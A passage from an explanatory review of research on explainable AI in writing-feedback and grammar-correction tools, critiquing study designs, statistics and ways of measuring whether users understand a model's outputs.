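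Shen and colleagues compared the models' scores with the editor's and found correlations of −0.03 for quality and −0.12 for structure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. So there was no sign that the tool gave higher scores to the abstracts the editor rated more highly. But there were only eight originals and sixteen revisions. Even if the calculation used all 24, the true correlation for quality could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. The study also had just one editor, and a second editor's scores might have differed from the first's as much as the models' did. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to find someone who can judge abstracts in all three fields.

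### What the writers asked the chat

The researchers also watched the session videos, 11 from the first task and all eight from the second, and counted every request for an explanation in the chat. They found 95 in the first task and 92 in the second.

In the first task, nine of the 11 people asked most often for similar sentences from published papers. In the second, seven of the eight asked most often for counterfactual explanations. Questions about the training data or the type of model almost disappeared, presumably because people already had the answers from the first task. Requests with a custom setting, such as a particular target label, rose from 21 to 37.

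Shen and colleagues conclude that writers' needs change over time, but the task also changed. In the first task, people mostly explored the tool with papers they had finished, while in the second they had to rewrite a stranger's abstract. One participant said they would use counterfactuals when time was short and similar sentences when they had longer, because they could learn more from the examples. If others felt the same, the shift has more to do with the task than with experience. The researchers could have separated the two by giving some people the rewriting task first.

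A counterfactual here was also a sentence that the writer could paste in. The chat's built-in tutorial suggested asking for a rewrite with the same label to improve style, and such a rewrite is a paraphrase. In the second task, then, writers who asked for the most popular explanation were often asking for text to use. That may be what writers want, but these requests are weak evidence of whether they want to understand the tool. The counts also partly reflect the tutorial's recommendations.

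### Several differences at once

Even if people did prefer the chat, we can't tell which of its features they preferred. It showed one explanation at a time, suggested the next step, kept track of the context, handled typed questions and let people change settings. The panel lacked most of these features. A panel with the same settings and a short note saying "start here" might have done just as well.

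Participants' comments suggest this is a real possibility. Some said the ability to customise explanations was the most important reason for their preference, and all 13 used the settings, though a panel can have settings too. The researchers suggest adding buttons and sliders to a future version of the chat because people found the panel easy to learn.

A cleaner study would compare four versions: a chat and a panel, each with and without the suggested next steps, with everything else held constant. This would separate the effect of the chat from that of the suggestions, but it would need more than 13 participants.

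Both systems also gave explanations, and the study had no version that gave only labels and advice, so it can't show that explanations are better than none. One system could have been more pleasant to use even if both were useless, and the scores might have looked much the same if both were excellent.

### Changing one thing at a time

More recent studies outside writing have tried to isolate the effect of conversation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard (a panel of charts and controls) for explaining a model trained on heart disease data. Each participant used both, and they found the chat easier to start with and clearer about which patient an answer referred to. The dashboard let them see the model's general behaviour and the individual case side by side. It also made clear that the model was separate from the chatbot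 that explained it. This separation would matter for a writing tool like ConvXAI, where one model labels the sentence and another rewrites it, because a writer could easily mistake the two for a single model.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) kept the explanations identical and changed only the help that came with them. Their 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Everyone saw a model's prediction and charts of how factors such as the weather and the time of day had contributed to it. One group could ask an LLM chatbot about the charts, and the other could read a fixed list of questions and answers. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

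The researchers then took the help away and tested what participants had learned. The chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, and the fixed-answer group 47%. For questions about where the model went wrong, the figures were 34% and 31%. The average error in participants' own predictions was about 101 bicycles in the chat group and 98 in the fixed-answer group. None of these differences was significant, and participants made only modest use of the help.

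Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much. That seems too confident, since with 42 people the results on understanding are consistent with anything from a moderate advantage for the fixed answers to a fairly large one for the chat. Still, they compared the chat with a decent written guide that gave the same explanations, which the ConvXAI study did not do, and they found no clear benefit from being able to talk.

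The content of a chatbot's answers may matter more than the conversational format. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about explanations of a credit decision. The participants generally interpreted what an explanation showed correctly. When they wanted to know something it didn't show, they tended to make up an answer without noticing. Some saw that a factor had counted against an applicant and concluded that raising its value would raise the score, which doesn't follow. The student with the abstract would make a similar mistake if she saw "examine" among the six highlighted words and assumed that deleting it would change the label.

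The researchers then gave the same people a dashboard with all the explanations, followed by a chatbot that chose the right explanation for each question. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. Some participants took a second explanation as confirming their misreading of the first. This result counts against the approach of ConvXAI and SelectXAI, which both rely on giving writers access to many kinds of explanation.

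In the follow-up experiment, Xuan and colleagues recruited 316 people online and added one component at a time. The first group saw only an explanation with a brief note on what it conveyed. The second could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. The third group's chatbot also supplied another explanation that could answer the question. Everyone later took a ten-question test on new cases without the chatbot. With feature attributions, the three groups scored 49%, 62% and 76%. With charts of how the prediction changes as one factor varies, they scored 40%, 49% and 72%.

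The second and third groups differed only in the additional explanation, so we can attribute the gain between them to it. The gain from the first group to the second is harder to attribute, because the second group got both the chatbot and the warnings and spent about five and a half minutes longer on the study. The test also favoured people who had learned to be suspicious, because the right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". But the chatbot groups had learned more than caution, since they did better on the other questions as well. With feature attributions, accuracy on those questions was 68% in the first group and 80% in the third.

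### Trust and reliance in a larger study

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared explanations given in a chat with explanations shown in a panel, in a study of 306 people. Participants judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice, which was right for seven of the ten. Because the loan records contain the correct answers, the researchers could tell when a participant was right to change their mind.

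Each participant belonged to one of five groups. The first saw the advice with no explanation. The second could view five kinds of explanation in a dashboard, and the third could get the same five through a chat by choosing from set options. The fourth used a version of this chat that brought up the factors each person had said were important. The fifth could type anything to a chatbot built on GPT-4.

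| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chat | Tailored chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

The second and third rows together measure appropriate reliance. A good explanation should raise both, because people would follow sound advice and resist bad advice. Here the explanations made people more likely to follow advice of either kind. The dashboard and the chats all made people significantly less willing to stick to a correct answer. Only the menu chat made people significantly more likely to follow correct advice, compared with no explanation. Final accuracy hardly changed, and every group scored below the 70%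 that people would have achieved by accepting all the advice.

In their abstract, He and colleagues say that the chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests don't support this. They found no significant difference between the dashboard and the menu chat on either measure. They report no support for their prediction about understanding, and claim partial support for the one about trust based on a slightly higher average.

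*Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), an earlier thesis on the first four groups, reports the averages behind these tests. People rated their understanding of the important factors at 4.24 out of 5 with the menu chat and 4.09 with the dashboard, a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The dashboard was ahead by a similar amount on understanding the system as a whole, 4.13 to 3.95. General trust was nearly identical, at 3.41 and 3.40. With about 60 people in each group, each estimated difference could be off by roughly 0.35 standard deviations, so either interface could still have a modest advantage.

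The study also tested understanding by asking participants to name the three factors that mattered most to their decision and comparing their answers with the model's own ranking of eleven factors. A perfect match scores 1. By the usual formula, someone who names the top factor first, followed by the fourth and the sixth, scores about 0.87, and random choices average about 0.59. People without explanations scored 0.79, while those using the dashboard and those using the menu chat both averaged 0.88. The improvement is real, but it could overstate the gain in understanding because one of the five explanations displayed the model's ranking, which people could have copied.

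He and colleagues planned to test four hypotheses, so they set the significance threshold in advance at 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 to account for multiple comparisons. They calculated that they needed 244 people to detect a medium-sized effect. They added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so its results are more exploratory.

The GPT-4 group's results are nonetheless the most worrying in the study. This group spent the longest on the task and reported slightly, but not significantly, higher engagement than the others. It scored significantly worse on tested understanding than the dashboard group and the other two chat groups. When wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, participants in the GPT-4 group kept their answer only 11% of the time, significantly less often than those in the dashboard group. He and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made people feel they understood more than they did.

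The chat logs show that people used the chatbot as a second adviser, which is another possible cause. About 40% of the group's 1,946 messages were based on questions the system had suggested, but people also asked the chatbot directly whether the applicant was creditworthy. Writers in the ConvXAI study similarly used counterfactuals to get GPT-3 to write their sentences.

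## Comparing feedback with and without explanations

Both of Shen and colleagues' systems gave explanations, so comparing them can't show whether explanations help writers at all. Testing that requires a control group that gets the same feedback without explanations. Few studies of writing tools have isolated the effect of explanations, because the version with them usually differs in other ways too.

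### What the control group should get

A study could show one group of students the label "purpose", the advice to write a "background" sentence and a reason for the advice, and show a control group only the label and the advice. If the first group writes better abstracts, the reason probably helped. But if the researchers ask an LLM separately for "feedback" and "feedback with reasons", the model may flag different problems, and one group may do better because it got better advice. It is safer to generate the suggestions with reasons once and delete the reasons for the control group.

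The tool's verdicts should also be comparable across groups, because a verdict can affect people more than an explanation of it. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*, tested two additions to an automated grade: a written account of the system as a whole and a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially how far it was from the student's own estimate. If one group had happened to get more disappointing grades, the resulting difference in trust or motivation could easily have looked like an effect of the explanations.

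Explanations also take time to read, and in a loan study by He and colleagues, the groups that received them took longer. A student may improve her abstract just by spending ten more minutes on it. To control for this, researchers can give the control group a placebo, a text of similar length that contains no real reason, such as "The system compared your sentence with many others." They can also fix the time for both groups, though this puts explanations at a disadvantage if they only help when read slowly.

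Both groups also need the same way of changing the text. If one group can accept a finished sentence with a click and the other has to write its own, the study mostly compares two ways of editing rather than feedback with and without explanations.

Many trials of AI feedback have no such control because they were designed to answer a different question. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) notes that only a few studies had measured students' outcomes, and that these compared AI feedback with no feedback or with comments written in advance. Its own trial, with 354 undergraduates, used a tougher comparison. Some students got feedback from human graders who had seen AI suggestions, and others from human graders alone. The AI suggestions led to better revisions, but they could have changed anything in the graders' comments, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of explanations.

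### Three versions of one tool

Bai and colleagues came closer to isolating explanations in their revision experiment with iRULER, the rubric tool. All three groups got scores and edits from the same model, GPT-4.1, and could accept or reject each edit. The groups differed as follows:

| | General comment | Rubric with scores | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Overall | Overall and for each criterion | Overall and for each criterion |
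| Reasons for the score | A comment of two or three sentences | None | "Why" this level and "why not" the others |
| How to get an edit | Type a request in a chat box | Type a request in a chat box | Click on the level to aim for |
| Reason for each edit | None | None | A short note |

The 48 participants, 16 in each group, were university students fluent in English. They revised argumentative essays that learners of English had written on whether students should have part-time jobs and whether restaurants should ban smoking. Each essay was about 200 words and scored around 60 out of 100. In an hour-long video call, participants first revised one essay without AI. They then revised two essays on the other topic with their version of the tool, and finally revised another essay on the first topic, again without AI.

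Two LLM judges, language models that score texts in place of human raters, measured how much each essay improved. Both were GPT-4.1 with different instructions, and Bai and colleagues found that their scores agreed fairly well with those of two English tutors. The rubric-based judge chose a level for each of four criteria: content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. The text-based judge considered the same four but gave a single score. These were the average gains, in points out of 100, when people had the tool:

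| | General comment | Rubric with scores | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-based judge | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Text-based judge | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |

The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction for up to 25 comparisons, which gave a significance threshold of 0.002. The full system scored significantly higher than the general comment on both judges. Its lead over the rubric with scores was significant on the text-based judge (p = 0.0003) but not on the rubric-based one. The two leads were similar, at 7.5 and 7.0 points, so the judges gave nearly the same result. The paper doesn't give the p-value for the lead on the rubric-based judge, which may have only just missed the strict threshold. It reports no significant difference between the general comment and the rubric with scores on either judge.

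The analysis also adjusts for how many rounds of revision people did. The tool affected this number, and the general-comment group needed the most rounds. Adjusting for something the tool changes can make its effect look larger or smaller than it was, but the unadjusted gaps are wide enough that the full system probably did outperform the general comment.

### Reading reasons or accepting edits

The comparison with the group that received a general comment is the least informative about explanations, because that group lacked a rubric and some of its members found the feedback discouraging. One said that the score stayed the same after they made changes, "which made me want to give up". Discouraged writers will probably revise less, whatever feedback the other groups receive.

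The rubric with scores is a better control, but the full system added both reasons for the scores and one-click example revisions. Either addition could have produced the roughly seven extra points.

The example revisions were probably better than the edits other writers got from the chat box. When a writer clicked on a higher level, the system sent the model the draft, the rubric, the current and target levels, and the "why not" explanation for the target level. It told the model to make the fewest changes that would reach the target. The chat box sent only the draft and the writer's request, so someone who typed "make this more convincing" got an edit from a model that didn't have the rubric, unless they had copied parts of it into the request. The judges scored the revised drafts on the same criteria that the example revisions were meant to satisfy.

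The explanations could therefore have improved the essays even if nobody had read them. For example, a "why not" explanation might be that an essay repeats "good" and "important" when the top level for vocabulary requires a wider range of words. The model can use this to choose which words to replace, and the writer only has to accept the edit.

The evidence from how people used the system is inconclusive. Per essay, they opened "why not" explanations about five times, "why" explanations nearly four times and example revisions nearly three times, but they rated the example revisions most helpful (2.56 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 2.00 for "why not" and 1.88 for "why"). One participant was frustrated that the rubric "did not exactly tell me what to improve on", but found it easier to see what to improve after trying the example revisions. Another preferred the system to Grammarly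 and QuillBot because it showed why it gave a score.

Bai and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 36 people wrote rubrics instead of revising essays, with the same three kinds of feedback. The rubric-based judge gave their rubrics average scores of 78.4 with the general comment, 79.7 with scores alone and 86.3 with the full system, and the full system's score was significantly higher than the other two. People rated "why not" explanations as the most helpful feature, at 2.67, ahead of example revisions at 2.33. They found scores alone significantly less helpful than the full system, while the general comment fell in between. Reasons may matter more when people are working out what they want to say than when they are revising someone else's essay. But only 12 people in this experiment used the full system, and it again combined reasons with ready-made revisions.

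A fourth group could separate the two. It would get the same one-click revisions, still generated using the "why not" explanations, but wouldn't see any reasons. The difference in results between this group and the group using the full system would show what people gain from reading the reasons.

The experiment also does not show whether anyone understood the scoring model better. Bai and colleagues suggest that their system lets people anticipate how it will score a draft, an ability called forward simulation. They could have checked this by asking participants to guess each score before seeing it, but they asked only about qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and confidence.

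### Asking the same chatbot for reasons

*Explanations from ChatGPT* (Mousazadeh, 2026) used a simpler design. Mousazadeh randomly assigned 50 intermediate learners of English in Iran, aged 15 to 20, to two groups of 25. Over five weeks, each learner wrote two argumentative essays, got feedback on them from ChatGPT 3.5 and revised them. The learners took tests in the first and last weeks.

Only the instructions to ChatGPT differed between the groups. For the control group, the instructions were to give feedback on grammar, vocabulary and structure. For the other group, they were also to explain the relevant rule for each problem and give an example of correct usage. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably give better feedback in both conditions.

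| | With explanations | Without explanations | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 68.32% to 78.56% | 67.84% to 71.20% | 6.88 points |
| Overall writing (four-point scale) | 2.48 to 2.84 | 2.52 to 2.76 | 0.12 points |
| Self-reported metacognition (52 items) | 37.24 to 39.16 | 38.48 to 40.00 | 0.40 points |

The share of errors that learners corrected rose by 10.24 percentage points with explanations and by 3.36 points without them, a difference of 6.88 points (p = 0.005). In an essay with 30 errors, this would mean about two more corrections.

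The groups did not differ significantly on the other two measures. The writing scale covered development, focus and organisation, language, and conventions. Learners reported their metacognition, meaning their awareness and control of their own thinking and learning, by answering 52 true-or-false questions. They may have become better at monitoring their writing without noticing it, or they may have described themselves as they would like to be.

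These null results are weak evidence that explanations make no difference. At the end of the study, the explanation group was ahead by 0.08 points on the writing scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.48. The upper end is larger than either group's gain over the five weeks. The study could therefore have missed a worthwhile benefit to overall writing, or a moderate harm.

The positive result has problems too. A rule and an example for every error make the feedback longer, and Mousazadeh doesn't report its length or how long people spent revising. The learners with explanations may have corrected more errors because they gave each one more attention. ChatGPT also wrote the two kinds of feedback separately, so it may have found more errors, or described them more precisely, when it had to justify each one. Some of the control group's feedback probably contained reasons as well,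 because chatbots often include them unprompted, and that would make the real effect of explanations larger than the measured one.

The "example of correct usage" may also have given learners the answer. If a learner wrote "She depends of her parents", ChatGPT might have stated the rule and then given the example "She depends on her parents", which the learner could copy while ignoring the rule. A fairer comparison would give both groups the corrected phrase but only one group the rule.

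It is also unclear what the accuracy figures measure. Mousazadeh defines accuracy as the percentage of errors that learners correctly revised after receiving feedback. This measures how well they used the feedback, but someone could score 100% by copying every correction and still make the same mistakes in the next essay. The paper also doesn't explain how accuracy could be measured before the study's feedback began, since it describes no ChatGPT feedback in the first week.

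In the first and last weeks of the study, participants looked for deliberate errors in texts they hadn't written, corrected them and explained their corrections. This task could have provided better evidence of learning by showing whether participants could use a rule without the tool, but the paper reports no separate results for it.

### Explaining grammar corrections

Researchers in language technology were adding explanations to grammar correction before chatbots became common. Grammar suits this work because a short rule can often fully justify a correction. Most of these researchers tested whether people found the explanations useful or correct, but didn't compare learners who had explanations with learners who didn't.

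In *Interpretability for Language Learners Using Example-Based Grammatical Error Correction*, Kaneko, Takase and colleagues (2022) described a system that shows a similar correction from its training data alongside its own. If it changes "They have tremendous problem" to "They have a tremendous problem", it might also show a sentence with the same mistake, "This has tremendous problem", and its correction.

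The example also has some influence on the correction, so it is more than a plausible illustration. The researchers stored the model's internal state at every word of its training sentences, along with the word that came next. When the system corrects a new sentence, it finds the 16 stored states closest to its current one and uses the words that followed them to calculate probabilities for the next word. It averages these probabilities with the model's ordinary ones. If the ordinary model gives "a" a probability of 60% and the stored examples give it 90%, the system uses 75%. It then shows the writer the sentence pair from the closest match.

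Three annotators with intermediate or advanced English judged 990 examples, covering 330 sentences and three ways of choosing examples. They found 68.8% of the system's examples useful for understanding or deciding on a correction, compared with 52.4% of those chosen by a separate language model and 28.8% of those chosen by looking for sentences with the same correction. The gap between the first two percentages suggests that, at least here, examples that contributed to the correction were more useful to people.

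Kaneko and colleagues also conclude that giving examples is better than giving none, because more than half of theirs were useful. This doesn't follow, because the annotators never worked without examples, so we don't know how many corrections they would have understood anyway. Useless examples might also waste time or mislead people. To support the conclusion, the researchers would have needed to ask learners to accept or reject corrections with and without examples, and compare how often they decided correctly.

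Fei, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations*, introduced EXPECT, a set of 21,017 corrections labelled with the type of error and the words that show why it is an error. For example, in "I enjoy study accounting", "study" should be "studying". A beginner might think the verb needs "-ing" to match "accounting". The label "gerund" and the highlighted word "enjoy" point to the actual rule that "enjoy" takes the "-ing" form. Unlike the feature attribution for the student's abstract, this highlighting identifies the words that justify the correction in English, which may not be the words that influenced the correction model.

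The researchers trained a model on these labels and asked five second-language learners to rate its explanations for 1,001 corrections. The learners found 84% to 88% of the explanations helpful. However, the model explained only 82% to 84% of the corrections, so roughly 70% to 74% of all corrections had a helpful explanation.

In a separate test, the model identified exactly the same words and error type as the human labels in about 68% of cases, which is less often than the learners' ratings might suggest. Exact agreement is a strict standard, and people labelling the same sentences reached only 69%. Still, some of the explanations that learners called helpful may have been incomplete or wrong, since a learner who doesn't know a rule would have trouble noticing a mistake in an explanation of it.

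In *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, Song, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language teachers to check whether explanations were correct. The researchers first gave GPT-4 pairs of German sentences, one with errors and one corrected, and asked it to explain every change. GPT-4 covered only about 60% of the real changes, and about a third of the changes it described were not real. For example, it sometimes claimed that a word had moved when it hadn't.

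The researchers then split the job into two steps, with one model listing the changes and GPT-4 explaining each one. Two German teachers judged 1,865 of 1,986 explanations fully correct, or 93.9%. GPT-4 skipped some of the 2,082 listed changes, so it correctly explained about 90% of the total. In most of the faulty explanations, GPT-4 described the change wrongly but gave the right reason. A Chinese teacher judged 296 of 302 explanations correct, or 98%. Both tests used corrections from existing datasets, but a real tool would also have to explain its own bad corrections.

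A correct explanation can still teach very little if it leaves out the general rule. When the system corrected the German phrase "mit 2 Zimmer" (with two rooms) to "mit 2 Zimmern", GPT-4's explanation was that the noun needed the dative case. It didn't mention that the preposition "mit" always requires the dative, which a learner could use next time. Song and colleagues didn't test any learners, so we don't know how much such omissions matter.

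More recent projects have mostly produced better data. For *EXCGEC* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 explained the corrections in 10,000 Chinese samples, and annotators trained in linguistics kept 8,216 (82%) of them, with about two corrections each. If failures were independent, about 91% of the individual explanations were acceptable, compared with 98% in Song and colleagues' Chinese test. The two teams used different sentences and standards, but the comparison suggests that 98% was somewhat optimistic. Ye and colleagues then measured how closely other models' explanations matched the reference explanations and checked these measures against human ratings.

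*ArabiGEE* (2026) presents a scheme for Arabic with 28 types of error and 374 types of explanation. It can distinguish several errors of the same type within one word, which earlier Arabic schemes could not. Resources like these should make explanations more precise. Finding out how much they help learners will require tests in which people write, revise and then write again.

### From corrected errors to better writing

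A grammar rule tells the learner almost everything she needs to correct an error, but larger changes often take more than knowing the reason for them. If a tool explains that an essay's argument is underdeveloped, the writer still has to think of a better argument. This could be why explanations in Mousazadeh's study were associated with more corrected errors but no clear gain in overall writing, although a study of 50 people may have been too small to detect one. The iRULER experiment found large gains for whole essays, but its system could also write the better version.

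To see whether people had learned, Bai and colleagues compared the two essays that participants revised without AI. They subtracted each person's gain on the first essay from their gain on the last. For example, someone who improved the first essay by 5 points and the last by 15 would score 10. On the rubric-based judge, the averages were 4.19 for the general comment, 6.33 for the rubric with scores and 9.66 for the full system, which scored significantly higher than each of the other groups. On the text-based judge, the full system averaged 9.73, significantly above the 4.17 for the general comment but not significantly above the rubric with scores.

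The final essay provides the best evidence in the experiment that people gained something from the tool besides its edits, because each participant revised a different essay from before and couldn't reuse the AI's sentences. All three groups improved, though, which suggests that some of the gain came from practice. Participants also revised the final essay within the same hour, so they may have remembered what the tool rewarded, such as more varied vocabulary, without any lasting change in how they write.

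Even if people did learn, they may not have learned from the explanations. Those using the full system had seen several example revisions by then, and people can learn from examples alone. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave thousands of people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Participants then practised rewriting cover letters in different ways before taking a test without AI. In one experiment with 2,238 people, some practised with a tool that returned a rewritten letter. Their test letters were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone, and the advantage was just as large a day later.

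In another experiment, with 2,997 people, those who practised with the tool wrote slightly better letters (by 0.20 standard deviations) than those who received revisions and personal comments from professional editors. Independent raters were equally likely to choose writers from either group for an interview, so the difference may have little practical importance. But the editors' comments gave people no measurable advantage over the AI's rewrites, probably because the rewrites followed the five principles more closely than the editors' versions did.

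Lira and colleagues then showed some people a single AI-revised letter, with no further practice. These people improved as much as those who had practised with the tool. The lesson had already given everyone general reasons for the changes, so the result shows that someone who knows the principles can learn a good deal by comparing a text before and after revision. It doesn't show that people can learn from examples alone. People in the iRULER experiment could also have learned by comparing versions, because they had the rubric's criteria in front of them and could see each edit in their essay.

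Adding one group to Lira and colleagues' last experiment would test explanations much more directly. This group would see the same revised letter with a reason beside each change and have as long to study it as everyone else. If they wrote better letters on their own the next day than people who saw the letter without reasons, the reasons would be the most likely cause.

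## Testing whether writers understand the tool

Bai and colleagues never tested whether iRULER's users could predict its scores. Most studies of writing tools likewise just ask people whether they understand. Researchers elsewhere in explainable AI have developed harder tests, mostly using loan applications, film reviews and photographs. Nearly all of these tests would also work for a tool that labels sentences.

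### What there is to understand

The student with the abstract might know that her tool sorts sentences by their wording and compares their order with published abstracts. She might also know how to get a useful comment out of it and when to ignore one. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) call the first kind of knowledge, knowing that something is so, "comprehension" and the second, knowing how to do something, "enabledness". Either can be shallow or deep. In their example, a learner of English can put a sentence into the present progressive ("she is writing") without knowing when that tense is appropriate. This is shallow enabledness, which becomes deep once the learner uses the tense competently in speech and writing.

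Researchers also use the term "mental model" for a person's internal picture of a system. A functional mental model covers how to use the system, and a structural one also covers how it works. Most writers need only a functional model, but many of the questions researchers ask are about how the system works.

Researchers have five main instruments for measuring understanding. For the abstract tool, the questions might look like this:

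| Instrument | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I understand why the tool gave this label", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
| Comprehension quiz | The tool shows 0.95 beside "purpose". What does this number mean? |
| Forward simulation | Which of the five labels will the tool give this new sentence? |
| Predicting the effect of an edit | The tool labelled this sentence "purpose". Will the label change if you delete "we examine"? |
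| Choosing between models | Three models gave this sentence the same label, for these reasons. Which model will be right most often on new abstracts? |

### Self-ratings and quizzes

A self-rating measures perceived understanding. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with an AI system's help. After each meal, people rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 to 5. Those who saw explanations averaged 3.84 and those who saw only recommendations averaged 3.67, a small but significant difference. Shen and colleagues relied on ratings of this kind to compare ConvXAI and SelectXAI.

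Such a rating takes seconds to collect and shows how people feel about the tool, but not whether the feeling is justified. It is also vague, because a writer who answers 4 may mean that the explanation was easy to read, that it sounded sensible, or that she could guess the next label. Rong and colleagues warn in their survey that a single statement can't cover all these aspects.

A quiz is more specific because its questions have right and wrong answers. If a writer takes the 0.95 for a 95% chance that the label is right, the designers can identify the mistake and reword the display. Another useful question would be whether the tool checks that a claim is true. It doesn't, and a writer who thinks it does could trust a false claim.

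However, a writer can know a fact about the tool without using that fact when she revises. She may also pick the right option through common sense, so researchers should give the same quiz to people who have never seen the tool. The researchers also need to know the correct answers themselves. That is easy for a confidence score but much harder for an assistant built on a large language model, since even its developers may not know why it gave a piece of advice.

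### Forward simulation: a worked example

Forward simulation avoids this last problem, because researchers can run the model and see what it does. In an invented example, thirty writers study some sentences along with the labels that a five-label model gave them. They then predict the model's labels for 20 new sentences and get 9 right on average, compared with 4 for random guessing. Next they study explanations for the original sentences and predict the same 20 labels again, without having learned the answers. This time they get 13 right on average, but when asked, they estimate that they got 16.

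The writers' tested understanding has risen from 9 of 20 sentences (45%) to 13 of 20 (65%). The gain of 20 percentage points equals 4 of the 11 sentences they had missed. They estimated that they would get 16 right, so they were overconfident by 3 sentences, or 15 percentage points. If they had estimated 10 the first time, their overconfidence would have tripled, from 1 sentence to 3, even as their predictions improved.

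The researchers need to test a group of writers because one writer's score is too uncertain. A writer who gets 13 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true success rate from 43% to 82%.

We also can't credit the explanations with the whole gain, because the writers saw the original sentences twice and had some practice at the task. A second group should study the sentences again without explanations. If that group improved from 9 to 11, the explanations would account for only two of the four extra correct predictions.

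Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a real test much like this one with 32 undergraduates. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 examples with the models' outputs and predicted the outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. Everyone had to answer every item, because a method that explains only a few cases would look too good if people could skip the rest. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but without a control group they couldn't rule out practice or the second look at the examples as the cause.

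### Matching the model without understanding it

The invented test has a serious flaw if the researchers pick the 20 sentences at random. Suppose the model labels 75% of sentences correctly, which is roughly the abstract tool's accuracy. An experienced editor who knows the correct labels but nothing about the model would match the model's labels on about 15 of the 20 sentences, and would beat the writers who had studied the explanations.

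Something similar could have happened in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which 183 people predicted what a simulated AI system would decide about a meal. The system was right 75% of the time, and the screen showed the meal's true fat content. Anyone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer every time would have scored about 75%, but participants averaged 64%.

The remedy is to include enough cases that the model gets wrong. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that knowing the truth was no better than tossing a coin. In the invented test, this would mean ten sentences of each kind, and the scores might then look like this:

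| | Ten sentences the model labels correctly | Ten sentences the model mislabels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor who has never used the tool | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Writer A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Writer B | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Both writers have the same total, but B is much better at anticipating the model's mistakes. Researchers should report the two columns separately, partly because a balanced test doesn't resemble everyday use. If the model were right 75% of the time, A would predict about 83% of its labels correctly (0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 30%) and B only 68%.

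Scoring people separately on the model's errors can reveal differences that don't show in the total. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing examples to explain an image model. One was tailored to the mistakes a person was likely to make, and the other was an older method. Each of 100 people saw examples chosen by one method and then predicted the model's labels for 15 pictures of birds, six of which the model had mislabelled. The two groups did about equally well overall, but on the six errors the group with tailored examples scored 46.3% and the other group 40.3%.

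This gap is weak evidence that tailoring helps, although the paper presents it as an advantage of tailoring. Even if we treat all the answers as independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Both groups missed more than half of the errors, yet they rated their understanding at just over 5 out of 7.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also raise scores by revealing the output. Suppose the student has to predict the model's label for a new sentence and sees the explanation "This sentence states the aim of the study." She will answer "purpose" without learning anything about how the model works. Numerical explanations can also reveal the output. LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, comes with the model's predicted probability, which nearly gives away the answer.

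Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested participants on the same items used in the explanations. Their own forward test used different items, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the explained examples to new ones. This makes the test fairer, but it also demands more of participants' memory because they couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. Some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

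Using separate test items doesn't help much if they are nearly identical to the explained ones. Someone who has seen the model label "In this paper, we examine trust" as "purpose" can guess the label for "In this paper, we examine risk" by analogy. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, therefore uses test questions that differ systematically from the explained ones. It also points out that if a model is usually right, an explanation that just supplies correct answers will help people predict it, even if whoever wrote the explanation knew nothing about the model. Including the model's errors in the test helps here too, because on those items the correct answer doesn't match the model's output.

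### Predicting the effect of an edit

A writer revising a sentence may care more about how her next edit will affect its label than about how the tool would label a new sentence. Hase and Bansal used film reviews to test whether people could predict the effect of an edit. The model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict how it would classify an altered version: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."

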